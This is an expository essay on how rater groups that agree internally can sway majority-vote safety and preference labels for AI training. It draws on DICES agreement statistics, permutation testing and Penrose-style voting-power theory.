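# Cohesive Rater Groups and Their Influence on Majority-Vote Labels

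## Majority-vote labels and the claim about cohesive groups

Developers train and test AI models partly on labels, which are short judgements people make about single items, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe or which of two replies is better. The people who make these judgements are called raters or annotators, and all the raters for a dataset form its rater pool. Raters often disagree, and developers usually keep the most common answer and discard the rest. Each rater has one vote, but some groups of raters may still have more influence than other groups of the same size because their members agree with one another more.

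Suppose ten raters judge whether a reply is safe. Four belong to one group, and all four say "safe". The other six belong to a second group and split three to three. "Safe" wins by 7 votes to 3, and the smaller group supplies the whole four-vote margin because the larger group's votes cancel out. The groups differ in cohesion, which is the extent to which a group's members give the same labels as one another.

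### How raters produce a label

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 raters in the United States read 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "no", "yes" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. A rater's judgement counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no". The researchers then excluded 19 raters for problems such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements on each conversation. Just over 60% of all judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

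In a preference judgement, a rater compares two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is. What counts as better depends on the instructions. Many projects give raters a fixed rubric, but the 3,603 raters behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), who lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, followed their own opinion. Some raters start from a machine's suggestion. In the project that *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, raters compared several replies on a five-point scale after reward models (models that learn from human judgements to score outputs) had filled in a provisional ranking. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a wider shift from people writing labels to people checking a machine's suggestions,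 and warns that raters tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Raters who start from the same suggestion may therefore agree because of it rather than because they share views.

Researchers usually ask several people to label the same item to improve quality, according to Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. One person may misread an item or lose attention, and if a correct label exists, the majority is more likely to choose it than a single rater is. A check in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, is consistent with this reasoning. Ten raters judged each sampled item, and the researchers compared their answers with the label that a language model had assigned. For chatbot responses, single judgements matched the model's label 72.6% of the time. The majority of the ten matched it for 82.7% of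 responses, even though ties counted as misses. Because the reference label came from a model, these figures are stronger evidence that pooling makes labels more consistent than that it makes them correct.

Carelessness is only one source of disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate failures to carry out the task from unclear instructions and from real differences in values. In the DICES data, they found raters who had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user was hostile, although the chatbot had answered safely and the task was to judge the chatbot. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing outright, a point on which the instructions gave little help. Majority voting counts all of these votes in the same way. So when a group splits evenly, we can't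 tell from the split alone whether its members hold different values or half of them misread the question.

### From several answers to one label

Majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its raters chose. Plurality vote gives it the most common label, even if fewer than half chose it. The two rules always agree when there are two options and an odd number of raters, but they can differ when there are three options. If 45 of 104 raters say "safe", 40 say "unsafe" and 19 say "unsure", plurality vote gives "safe", although 59 raters chose something else, and majority vote gives no label. Researchers use these terms loosely. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz call a label the majority label if half or more of the raters chose it, so two labels qualify when four raters split evenly between them. For rating scales, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025)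 uses "plurality vote" to mean the most common score in a group.

The panel, meaning the raters who label one item, is usually far smaller than 104. Aroyo and colleagues put the normal number at three to five. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces that number to a 2008 machine learning paper by Snow and colleagues, not to research on evaluation. Its simulations suggest that reliably comparing two models often takes more than ten raters per item.

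Panel size also affects how much cohesion matters, because members of a group can reinforce or cancel one another's votes on an item only if at least two of them rate it. If a group makes up 13 of a pool of 104 raters and a developer draws three at random for each panel, about a third of the panels will include someone from the group, but only about 4% will include two or more. The ten-rater example shows the effect under conditions that favor it.

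Both voting rules also discard the margin. A reply that 7 of 10 raters call safe gets the same "safe" label as one that all 10 call safe. Korn and Welty (2026) note in *Building better AI benchmarks* that items with quite different splits end up with the same plurality label. Anyone who receives only the labels cannot tell which items were close, let alone which group decided them.

Developers then use the labels to train safety classifiers, which screen prompts or replies for harmful content, and reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots. The labels also serve as the answer key in evaluations. In the definition that Pandita and colleagues use, the standard accuracy score is the share of items on which the plurality vote of a model's answers equals the plurality vote of the raters' answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues,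 2025) describes how evaluators also merge several human ratings into one "gold" label per item and check AI judges against these labels before letting the judges replace human raters.

### How developers settle disagreement now

Oesterling and colleagues write that practitioners currently tend to resolve disagreement over safety labels by majority vote, and Munir and colleagues call this the standard practice. Projects from 2025 and 2026 support this for safety labels and test sets, though with many variations.

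*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, had three workers label each item in the last stage and used the majority label. A senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three disagreed. In the earlier stages, two raters worked on each item and discussed their differences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, also used three raters per item. They were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and reached no majority on 11. Two raters therefore outvoted the third on just over a quarter of the items, which roughly indicates how often a majority vote could favour some raters over others.

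Other projects use an adjudicator instead of a majority vote. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset for screening requests that combine images and text, two annotators labelled each item and agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (85.5%). Two people who disagree have no majority, so the remaining 4,032 items went to adjudication. Another 932 items went to adjudication because a model's independent assessment differed from the label both annotators had chosen. Choosing an adjudicator over a vote can change many labels. In DICES, safety experts and the crowd's majority gave different labels to 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

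In some pipelines the raters are AI models. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) has three models label each image and debate when they disagree. If they still disagree, three stronger models vote, and the dataset records every 2–1 result. For requests and responses, *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) replaces the two-way majority vote with a five-level scale that combines three safety models' verdicts. The clear "safe" and "unsafe" levels require unanimity, and the three levels between them show disagreement.

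Preference data follow a different pattern, and much of the training data involves no vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four judgements for each comparison but trained on one drawn at random, because a single judgement is typical in practice. It used majority labels for the test set. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most with one another, and averaged them. It excluded a comparison from reward-model training if even those three lay more than two points apart. Keeping the closest three rewards agreement more than a vote does, because it discards outlying judgements that a vote would still count. For *HPSv3* (2025), an image-scoring model, 9 to 19 people compared most of the image pairs, and training used only pairs with a confidence level above 95% among the annotators.

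### What the claim says

DICES provides real groups that make the ten-rater example relevant in practice. In *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured plurality size, which is the share of a group that chose the group's most common label, averaged over all conversations. It was 0.661 for the 13 multiracial raters, 0.744 for the 25 White raters and 0.835 for the White men among them. They remark that multiracial raters are by definition a less coherent group than the others, which is plausible because the category includes people of many different backgrounds. The claim to test is that majority vote gives a group like the White men more influence per rater than a group like the multiracial raters.

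A more familiar complaint is about group size. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz warned in 2021 that majority voting may sideline minority views. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cites their work for the finding that combined labels are closer to White raters' opinions than to Black raters', and attributes this to typical pools having too few Black raters. If the six raters in the example had all said "unsafe", the four would have lost 6 to 4 no matter how firmly they agreed, and the obvious remedy would have been to recruit more people from their group.

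Recruiting more raters does not give an evenly divided group more influence. If the six raters became twelve and split six to six, they would still give neither side an advantage. A group can also be both small and divided. Multiracial raters were the smallest racial group in DICES and had the lowest plurality size, so either their small number or their disagreement could explain low influence. A fair test of cohesion therefore has to compare groups of equal size.

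"More say" can also mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

It can mean greater success, in that the final label matches the choices of a cohesive group's members more often. In the example, the label matched all four members of the united group and three of the six in the divided one. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because "unsafe" would also have matched three of the six if it had won. No label can match more members of a group than the group's own most common label does, so a group's average success cannot exceed its plurality size. Under any method of choosing one label per conversation, that ceiling was 66.1% for the multiracial raters in DICES and 83.5% for White men. A gap in success could therefore appear even if the vote favoured no group.

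Decisiveness is a stronger reading, meaning how often the final label would have been different had a rater or a group voted otherwise. If the four had all said "unsafe", the result would have flipped to 7–3 the other way, so they were decisive. But the six could also have flipped it by all saying "unsafe", while no single rater could have done so alone. The example therefore supports the claim about success more clearly than the claim about decisiveness. The four prevailed because the six were divided, so what the example supports depends on how the other raters vote.

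The last reading is that models trained on these labels behave more as the cohesive group would wish. For this to be true, the group must win labels, and those labels must reach the model and change its behavior. The filter that *HPSv3* applied would have excluded an item with a 7–3 split from training, so the label the four raters won would have stayed in the dataset without affecting the model.

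## What it means for a rater group to be cohesive

In the ten-rater example, one group voted unanimously and the other split evenly. Real groups fall between these extremes, and different measures of their agreement can give opposite results. White raters in DICES were the most cohesive of the five racial groups by one measure, but tied with Asian raters for the least cohesive by another.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) sets out three measures of agreement within a group, and an index that compares agreement within the group to agreement between the group and everyone else. GRASP, short for "Group Associations in Perspectives", is the later name of the framework behind the plurality sizes quoted earlier.

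### Measuring agreement

Plurality size, defined earlier, is the share of a group's votes that go to the most common label, averaged over replies. If a group of five splits 4–1 on one reply and 3–2 on another, the shares are 0.8 and 0.6, so the plurality size is 0.7. It reaches 1 if the group is always unanimous, and it cannot fall below one half with two labels or one third with three.

Negentropy also takes account of how the remaining votes fall. It starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the available labels:

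entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the group that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. Negentropy is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, averaged over items. With three labels the highest entropy is ln 3, about 1.10, so a unanimous group scores 1.10 and a group spread evenly over the labels scores 0. A 3–2 split scores 0.43. If one of the two dissenters switches to "unsure", the split becomes 3–1–1 and the score drops to 0.15, although plurality size is 0.6 in both cases.

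Krippendorff's alpha works with pairs of raters instead of votes. It compares how often two members of a group disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Prabhakaran and colleagues work out the expected disagreement by imagining each rater's labels distributed at random across the conversations, with the number of each label held fixed. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

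Because alpha corrects for chance, two pairs of raters can have the same plurality size and very different alphas. Suppose two raters each call five of ten replies unsafe and agree on eight of the ten. By chance they would disagree on half the replies, but they disagree on only a fifth, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Two other raters each call just one reply unsafe, but not the same one, so they also agree on eight of the ten. Both pairs have a plurality size of 0.9. But raters who say "safe" nine times out of ten would disagree on only 18% of replies by chance, so the second pair's alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.18, or about −0.11.

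The Group Association Index, or GAI, divides agreement inside the group by agreement across its boundary. In the version that Prabhakaran and colleagues report, the top of the fraction is alpha. The bottom is cross-replication reliability, a similar calculation in which every pair has one member inside the group and one outside:

GAI = in-group agreement ÷ cross-group agreement

A GAI of 1 means that members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders. A group with an alpha of 0.30 and cross-group agreement of 0.20 has a GAI of 1.5, but so does a group with 0.06 and 0.04, whose members barely agree. The index therefore helps to find groups with a distinct outlook, but a high value doesn't show that a group is cohesive. Prabhakaran and colleagues also use the highest GAI on each demographic axis, such as age or race, to judge which axes matter most when recruiting raters.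 That maximum tends to be higher when an axis has many small groups, because there are more chances of an extreme value.

### The DICES-350 raters and conversations

The conversations and raters described earlier belong to DICES-350, the smaller of two DICES datasets. Aroyo and colleagues sampled the conversations from a collection of about 8,000, taking half from those already labeled "unsafe" and half from those labeled "safe". No conversation has more than five turns.

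Every rater judged every conversation, which is rare and very useful here because no group can look more cohesive than another just by receiving easier conversations. Each person made 350 judgements, but some groups are very small, with only nine White men and four multiracial women.

The recruitment plan crossed three age groups with four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White) to make twelve cells of equal size, none of them for multiracial raters. The raters reported their own demographics after finishing the task, and 16 of the original 123 identified as multiracial. After exclusions, 13 of these remained, nine men and four women. The group's size and gender mix were therefore unplanned.

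The exclusions, which removed 14 men and 5 women, can also affect cohesion. Dropping raters who gave every conversation the same label is a reasonable quality check, but it can lower a group's plurality size, because several raters who always say "safe" would agree with one another perfectly.

### Comparing real groups with random ones

A difference between groups of nine or thirteen people may be due to chance. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but these labels are not independent because each rater supplied 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They leave every label in place and shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 raters, so that the "White men" in any one shuffle are nine people picked at random. They recompute the group's score after each of many shuffles and count how often it is more extreme than the real group's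 score. If that happens in less than 5% of shuffles, they call the result significant.

The threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because a group with no shared outlook would pass about one time in ten. A real group is compared only with the upper end of the random groups' range if it scores above the middle, and only with the lower end if it scores below, so a group with no shared outlook could pass at either end.

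Testing many groups on many measures produces more false alarms. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report which results survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all reported findings. The procedure sorts the p-values (the shares of shuffles that were more extreme) from smallest to largest and gives each a limit. With 20 tests, the limits are 0.0025 for the smallest, 0.005 for the second, 0.0075 for the third and so on. The researcher finds the last p-value that is within its limit and keeps that result and all those before it. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 and no later one met its limit, only the first two results would survive.

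For DICES-350 there are 140 values, one for each of seven measures in each of 20 groups. Thirty-two pass the uncorrected threshold, compared with roughly 14 expected by chance, and six still pass after the correction. The measures overlap heavily, so these are far from 140 independent pieces of evidence. There are still more differences than chance would readily explain, although any single uncorrected result could easily be a false positive.

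### Which groups agreed most in DICES

The table gives the three in-group measures for the racial groups and for some of the smaller groups within them. A dagger (†) marks results that were significant only before correction, and a double dagger (‡) marks those that remained significant after it.

| Group | Raters | Plurality size | Negentropy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.744† | 0.498† | 0.145 |
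| Latine | 22 | 0.716 | 0.467 | 0.215† |
| Black | 23 | 0.705 | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.675 | 0.368 | 0.145 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.661† | 0.355† | 0.153 |
| White men | 9 | 0.835‡ | 0.724‡ | 0.218† |
| White women | 16 | 0.702 | 0.454 | 0.114† |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.745 | 0.530 | 0.238† |
| Black women | 16 | 0.718 | 0.441 | 0.213† |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.633† | 0.332† | 0.073† |
| Multiracial men | 9 | 0.688 | 0.432 | 0.190 |
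| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.674 | 0.470† | 0.041 |

White men are the only group whose in-group results stayed significant after correction, and theirs did so for both plurality size and negentropy. (One figure caption in *GRASP* describes them as agreeing significantly less than other groups, but its tables show the opposite.) Asian women had the lowest plurality size, below even that of multiracial raters, though both groups' results were significant only before correction.

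The groups rank differently by alpha. Latine women come first at 0.238, ahead of White men. White raters as a whole fall from first among the racial groups to joint last, slightly below multiracial raters. So White raters look cohesive and multiracial raters look divided when we count votes, but this contrast disappears once we correct for chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high cohesion among White men to their preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". People who favour the same answer will often agree whatever they are judging. Alpha corrects for this, but plurality size and negentropy do not.

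A rough calculation suggests that the preference is only part of the explanation. If nine raters ignored the conversations and said "safe" at random two times in three, close to the rate in the whole pool, their plurality size would be about 0.69. If they said "safe" three times in four, it would be about 0.76. White men reached 0.835. The calculation leaves out "unsure", which would lower both estimates. White men must therefore also have agreed on which conversations were unsafe. Their alpha of 0.218, the second highest of any group, supports this.

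White women had an alpha of 0.114, about half that of White men, and their plurality size was slightly below the permutation test's prediction for a random group of 16. White raters were therefore a mix of cohesive men and fairly divided women, and Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the men drive the group's high overall cohesion.

### Which measure matters for a vote

Plurality size is a better guide than alpha to what a group contributes to a vote. Alpha removes the agreement that comes from a shared preference for one label, but the vote tally includes it. Nine "safe" votes count as nine whether the raters thought hard about the reply or say "safe" to nearly everything.

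Three groups in DICES had nine members each, so we can compare them directly. On an average conversation, White men gave about 7.5 votes to their most common label and 1.5 to the other two combined, a lead of about six votes. Multiracial men gave 6.2 and 2.8, a lead of a little over three, and Asian women gave 5.7 and 3.3, a lead of less than two and a half. The alphas of White and multiracial men were close, at 0.218 and 0.190, despite the difference in their leads.

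Negentropy is less well suited to voting. By this measure, a 3–2 split in the five-person example is more cohesive than a 3–1–1 split, even though the leading label wins a plurality vote by only one vote in the 3–2 split and by two in the 3–1–1 split.

Alpha still helps in interpreting the agreement. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a group shares a view about particular replies, for example that jokes about a certain religion are harmful. Plurality size could be high simply because members habitually answer "safe", whereas a high alpha requires them to single out the same replies. Alpha is therefore better evidence that members see the same things in a conversation, while plurality size is better evidence of how many of them will give the same answer.

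Even so, plurality size can overstate a group's influence, because it is an average over all 350 conversations, including those on which nearly everyone agrees and an extra vote for the leading label changes nothing. If a group usually votes "safe" in a pool that mostly votes "safe", many of its votes will have no effect. Two groups can also have the same average but vote differently. One might be unanimous on half the conversations and evenly split on the rest, while the other splits three to one every time. Both would have a plurality size of 0.75, and which of them changed more labels would depend on how the other raters voted on each conversation.

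When panels have only three to five raters, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group give an item the same label may be more informative than alpha. This probability is 1 minus the observed disagreement in the formula for alpha. It counts agreement that comes from a shared preference, as a vote does, and it relates directly to what happens when two members of a group are on the same panel. Prabhakaran and colleagues report alpha but not this probability.

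### Why small groups look more cohesive

Another defect of plurality size is that it is higher in small groups even if their members have nothing in common. This matters a great deal for groups of this size.

Four people who toss coins will split 4–0 one time in eight, 3–1 half the time and 2–2 three times in eight. Their average plurality size is therefore

(1/8 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.75) + (3/8 × 0.5) = 0.6875

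These people have no shared view, yet on average more than two thirds of them choose the same label. Unless the split is exactly even, chance gives one label a lead, and even a small lead is a large share of a small group. When two labels are equally likely, the expected share choosing the more common one is roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√n, where n is the number of people. Exact calculation gives 0.64 for nine people, 0.61 for thirteen and 0.58 for twenty-five. The share approaches 0.5 only in very large groups.

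Asian women's plurality size of 0.633 is thus almost exactly what nine people tossing coins would produce, so it isn't evidence that almost two thirds of the group held a common view. The women didn't necessarily answer at random, though. They had a third option, "unsure", which spreads the votes more thinly, and their alpha was above zero at 0.073.

Negentropy has the same bias. The four multiracial women scored 0.470, higher than the 16 Black women at 0.441, but this order is misleading because the groups differ in size. The permutation test, which compares each group with random groups of the same size, reverses it. The multiracial women agreed less than four random raters would, a difference that was significant before correction, and the Black women agreed slightly more than 16 random raters would.

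Group size biases these comparisons in both directions. There were fewer multiracial raters than White raters, which raised multiracial raters' plurality size relative to White raters', so the true gap is probably somewhat wider than the observed one (0.661 versus 0.744). The nine White men were a smaller group than the 13 multiracial raters, so the bias inflates the gap of 0.174 between them. That gap narrows to 0.147 when we compare White men with multiracial men, who were equal in number, so group size accounts for little of White men's lead.

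Alpha is largely free of this upward bias because its expected value under random answering is close to zero for groups of any size. However, it still varies far more among small groups than among large ones.

### The thirteen multiracial raters

Among multiracial raters, agreement was low for the four women (alpha of 0.041) but not for the nine men (0.190). The men's alpha was practically the same as that of Asian men (0.193) and Black raters (0.193), well above that of White raters as a whole (0.145), and slightly higher than the permutation test would predict for a random nine. If multiracial raters were less coherent by definition, as Prabhakaran and colleagues remark, agreement should have been low among the men too.

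Those four women have a large effect on the result for the whole group. Thirteen people form 78 pairs, of which 36 consist of two men and 42 include at least one woman. So fewer than a third of the raters are involved in more than half of the comparisons that make up the group's alpha of 0.153. The alpha for the women alone is based on only six pairs. Although it is low, it was not significant in the permutation test, because four people picked at random from the pool will quite often agree that little.

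The evidence for division is somewhat stronger in the votes. Multiracial raters had a low plurality size and a low negentropy for a group of thirteen. Both results passed the uncorrected threshold, but neither survived correction, and they aren't independent because both measures use the same votes. The men's plurality size of 0.688 was also a little below expectation for nine people.

A mixed category may also be cohesive on one task and divided on another. People with different ancestries can still agree about whether a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. "White" and "Asian" also cover many nationalities, religions and political views, and the gap between White men and White women shows how divided a familiar category can be. We can't infer from the definition of "multiracial" how much its members will disagree about safety. The DICES results tentatively suggest that these 13 people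 were more divided in their votes than a typical group of that size.

### Offensive comments and generated images

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measures to a second dataset, D3, in which people judged how offensive social media comments were. *D3CODE* (2024) reports that the full dataset has 4,309 participants from 21 countries in eight regions, including North America, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). The GRASP analysis covers 4,554 comments. About 24 people labelled each one, with at least three from every region. Raters used a five-point scale or chose "unsure", and a score of 3 or more counted as offensive.

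Five of the eight regions had significantly high alphas after correction: North America (0.143), Sub-Saharan Africa (0.142), Western Europe (0.135), the Arab region (0.133) and Latin America (0.129). The Sinosphere had the lowest, at 0.087. These results rest on hundreds of raters per region, far more than any result in DICES. They show that region is associated with some shared sense of what is offensive, although the agreement is small. A common rule of thumb is to rely on labels only when alpha is at least about 0.8, and no group in D3 or DICES comes close.

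Narrower groups were not always more cohesive. Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 had an alpha of 0.177, above the figure for their region, but in the Indian cultural sphere all three age groups had alphas of about 0.06, well below the region's 0.103. D3 also shows that the GAI can be a misleading measure of cohesion. People over 50 in the Sinosphere had the highest GAI, 2.225, but their alpha of 0.137 was unremarkable by the permutation test. Their GAI was high mainly because their agreement with outsiders was only 0.061.

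The voting measures for D3 are unusable as printed. The column headed "plurality size" contains values as low as 0.152, which is impossible because the most common of six possible answers must get at least a sixth of the votes. The column headings appear to be mixed up. The values under "plurality agreement" run from 0.76 to 0.80 for the regions, about what plurality size should be when roughly three people from a region rate each comment. Three people answering by coin toss would score 0.75 on average, so even correctly labelled figures would be of little use.

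In the closest thing to a recent replication, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom judge 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and an AI-generated image. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, so the groups are larger and better balanced than in DICES. Each person rated about 50 pairs on two five-point scales, for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The analysis used the higher of the two scores. The researchers favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the dataset contains many hard cases.

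Several of the DICES patterns did not reappear. White men had an alpha of 0.254 and a GAI of 1.02, neither significant. White women, who were among the more divided groups in DICES, had the highest alpha of any combination of gender and ethnicity, at 0.293. South Asian women came second at 0.286, whereas Asian women had the lowest plurality size in DICES. The most distinctive groups consisted of young Black raters. Black Generation Z raters (aged 18 to 27) had an alpha of 0.326 and a GAI of 1.38, and both remained significant after correction.

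The tasks differ too much for this to refute the DICES results. The second dataset uses images instead of conversations, a finer scale, and somewhat different ethnic categories. The wording of the questions may also matter. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that White women often justified their ratings by pointing to possible harm to other people. Taking the higher of two scores, one of which is about other people, could bring out such a shared concern. But this explanation is a guess, because only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment and the researchers used a language model to summarise the comments.

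The comparison shows that cohesion is not a fixed trait of a demographic group. Roughly 60 White men judging images showed no unusual agreement, while nine White men judging chatbot replies showed a great deal. A developer who wants to know which groups will vote together has to measure cohesion on the task at hand.

The image study also does not answer the voting question, because Rastogi and colleagues report alpha and the GAI for each group but not plurality size. It has no multiracial category either. The other DICES dataset, which has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, has a larger multiracial group of 66 people. Each of these 66 people rated only part of the collection, and the GRASP analysis did not include them.

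## What a cohesive group gains in a two-option vote

Whether a group's agreement changes a label depends on how the other raters vote. Political scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1940s, because parties or countries that vote together may have more influence than their share of the votes. Their theory of voting power mostly covers choices between two options, which for raters could be "safe" and "unsafe".

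### Winning and deciding

A voter can often succeed without ever being decisive, as a voting rule from the early European Economic Community shows. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg could raise the total from 10 to 11 or from 12 to 13, but never from 11 to 12. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that Luxembourg was therefore never decisive. Yet it got the result it voted for in 32 of the 64 ways the six countries could vote yes or no, a success rate of one half.

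If the five members of a panel always agree, they all succeed every time, but none is ever decisive, because the other four would have settled the label anyway.

When everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, a simple formula connects the two quantities. Let d be the probability that a rater is decisive. Whenever she is decisive, she gets the label she chose. Otherwise the other raters have already settled it, and her coin matches their choice half the time. So:

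success = d + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½d

For Luxembourg, d is 0, so the formula gives a success rate of one half. Belgium was decisive in 12 of the 64 cases (19%) and successful in 38 (59%), as the formula predicts.

*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) shows that the formula holds only for independent votes with even odds, so it fails if raters share a leaning. One of the paper's alternative models draws a probability of voting "yes" at random between 0 and 1 and applies it to every voter. Among 101 voters who each toss a coin, each succeeds about 54% of the time and is decisive about 8% of the time. In the shared-leaning model, success rises to about 75% and decisiveness falls to 1%. Voters in this model usually agree with the majority, so they win more often but rarely change the result.

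So a group whose members usually see their own label win may have had little influence on the results. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) argues that success still matters in its own right when we assess a voting rule. For a labelled dataset, we can use success to see whose judgements the labels resemble and decisiveness to see whose votes they depended on.

### How agreement multiplies a group's pull

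Suppose a group makes up a share s of the rater pool, and each member chooses label A for a particular item with probability p. The other raters choose A with probability r. The average for the whole pool, q, is then:

q = sp + (1 − s)r

Measured from an even split, this becomes:

q − ½ = s(p − ½) + (1 − s)(r − ½)

The term s(p − ½) is the group's pull, the amount by which it moves the pool's average towards A or away from it. It is the group's share of the pool multiplied by how far its members lean to one side, so an evenly divided group has no pull, whatever its size. A unanimous third of the pool has a pull of 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17. If the same third splits 60–40, its pull drops to about 0.03. Even a group that made up the whole pool would have a pull of only 0.1 if it split 60–40, less than that of the unanimous third.

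We can also count this in net votes, meaning a group's votes for its preferred label minus its votes for everything else. Nine raters who vote 8–1 contribute seven net votes, and nine who vote 5–4 contribute one. By this count, White men in DICES had more net votes to contribute than the same number of Asian women.

Most projects do not ask the whole pool about every item. If a developer draws three raters at random from a large pool, each of them says A with probability q, and the three votes are independent. The probability that all three say A is q³, and the probability that exactly two do is 3q²(1 − q). Adding these gives the probability that A wins:

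3q² − 2q³

If a third of the pool always say A for this item and the rest toss coins, then q is 2/3 and A wins 74% of the time on panels of three. A would win just as often if every rater independently had a two-thirds chance of saying A. On random panels, a cohesive group therefore gains nothing beyond its effect on the pool's average. Its effect on the vote grows with panel size, because a larger panel reflects that average more reliably. With the same pool, A wins 79% of the time on panels of five and 88% on panels of eleven.

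In these three-person panels, a member of the united third gets her label 89% of the time, while a coin-tosser gets hers 72% of the time. Both are decisive 44% of the time, because either can change the label only when the other two raters disagree. The united rater's vote has no extra weight, but she gets her label more often because each of the other two raters is more likely than not to say A.

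The result depends on drawing raters at random. If each panel instead came entirely from the united third or entirely from the rest, in proportion to their numbers, A would win every united panel and half of the others, or 67% overall instead of 74%. A panel of three united raters gives A one more vote than it needs. On a mixed panel, a single united rater can decide the vote when the two coin-tossers disagree.

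### A bloc among coin-tossers

In DICES every rater judged every conversation, so all of a group's members voted on every item. The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose analysed a similar situation in a 1946 article and a short 1952 book. The article dealt with a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote the same way, surrounded by "indifferent" voters, who in effect toss coins. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, consider the article the first properly scientific discussion of voting power.

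Let the bloc have r members (a number of people here, not the probability used above), and let there be n other voters. Each of the others adds one vote to one side or the other. Their combined lead is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √n, because random votes largely cancel out. The bloc loses only if the others' lead against it is larger than r. For a large n, the probability that it gets its way is approximately:

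Φ(r/√n)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. If 100 voters choose by coin toss, the margin between the two options has a standard deviation of 10 votes. Ten united voters who join them add one standard deviation to their side, so they win about 84% of the time, which is Φ(1). If the ten split 7–3, they add a net four votes, and the option most of them prefer wins about 66% of the time, which is Φ(0.4). If they split evenly, each option is equally likely to win. The typical margin among random voters grows with the square root of their number, so a united group only has to grow at that rate to keep its success rate. Among 10,000 coin-tossers, 100 united voters also win about 84% of the time.

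A figure of about 70% for the same bloc measures its control, or decisiveness. In about 68% of votes, the 100 others are close enough to an even split for the bloc to settle the result whichever way it votes. In the remaining 32%, the others have already settled it, and the bloc is on the winning side half the time by luck. The bloc is therefore on the winning side in about 84% of all votes, which is 68% plus half of 32%. In symbols, control is 2Φ(r/√n) − 1. In 1946 Penrose defined power as the probability of winning minus one half, which gives 0.34 for this bloc, and in 1952 he doubled it, which gives 0.68.

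Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, set out Penrose's approximation that power is proportional to weight for voters or blocs with a small share of the total weight. As a bloc grows larger, each added member adds less control. Alongside 100 voters who each toss a coin, five united voters decide the outcome 38% of the time, ten decide it 68% of the time and twenty 95%.

A bloc can even have less power than its members had in total when they voted separately. Under the 1958 European rule, France, Germany and Belgium had individual powers totalling 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that as a bloc they would have had only 0.75. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) give two reasons in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*. Members of a bloc can no longer vote differently from one another, and votes beyond the number needed to win add nothing.

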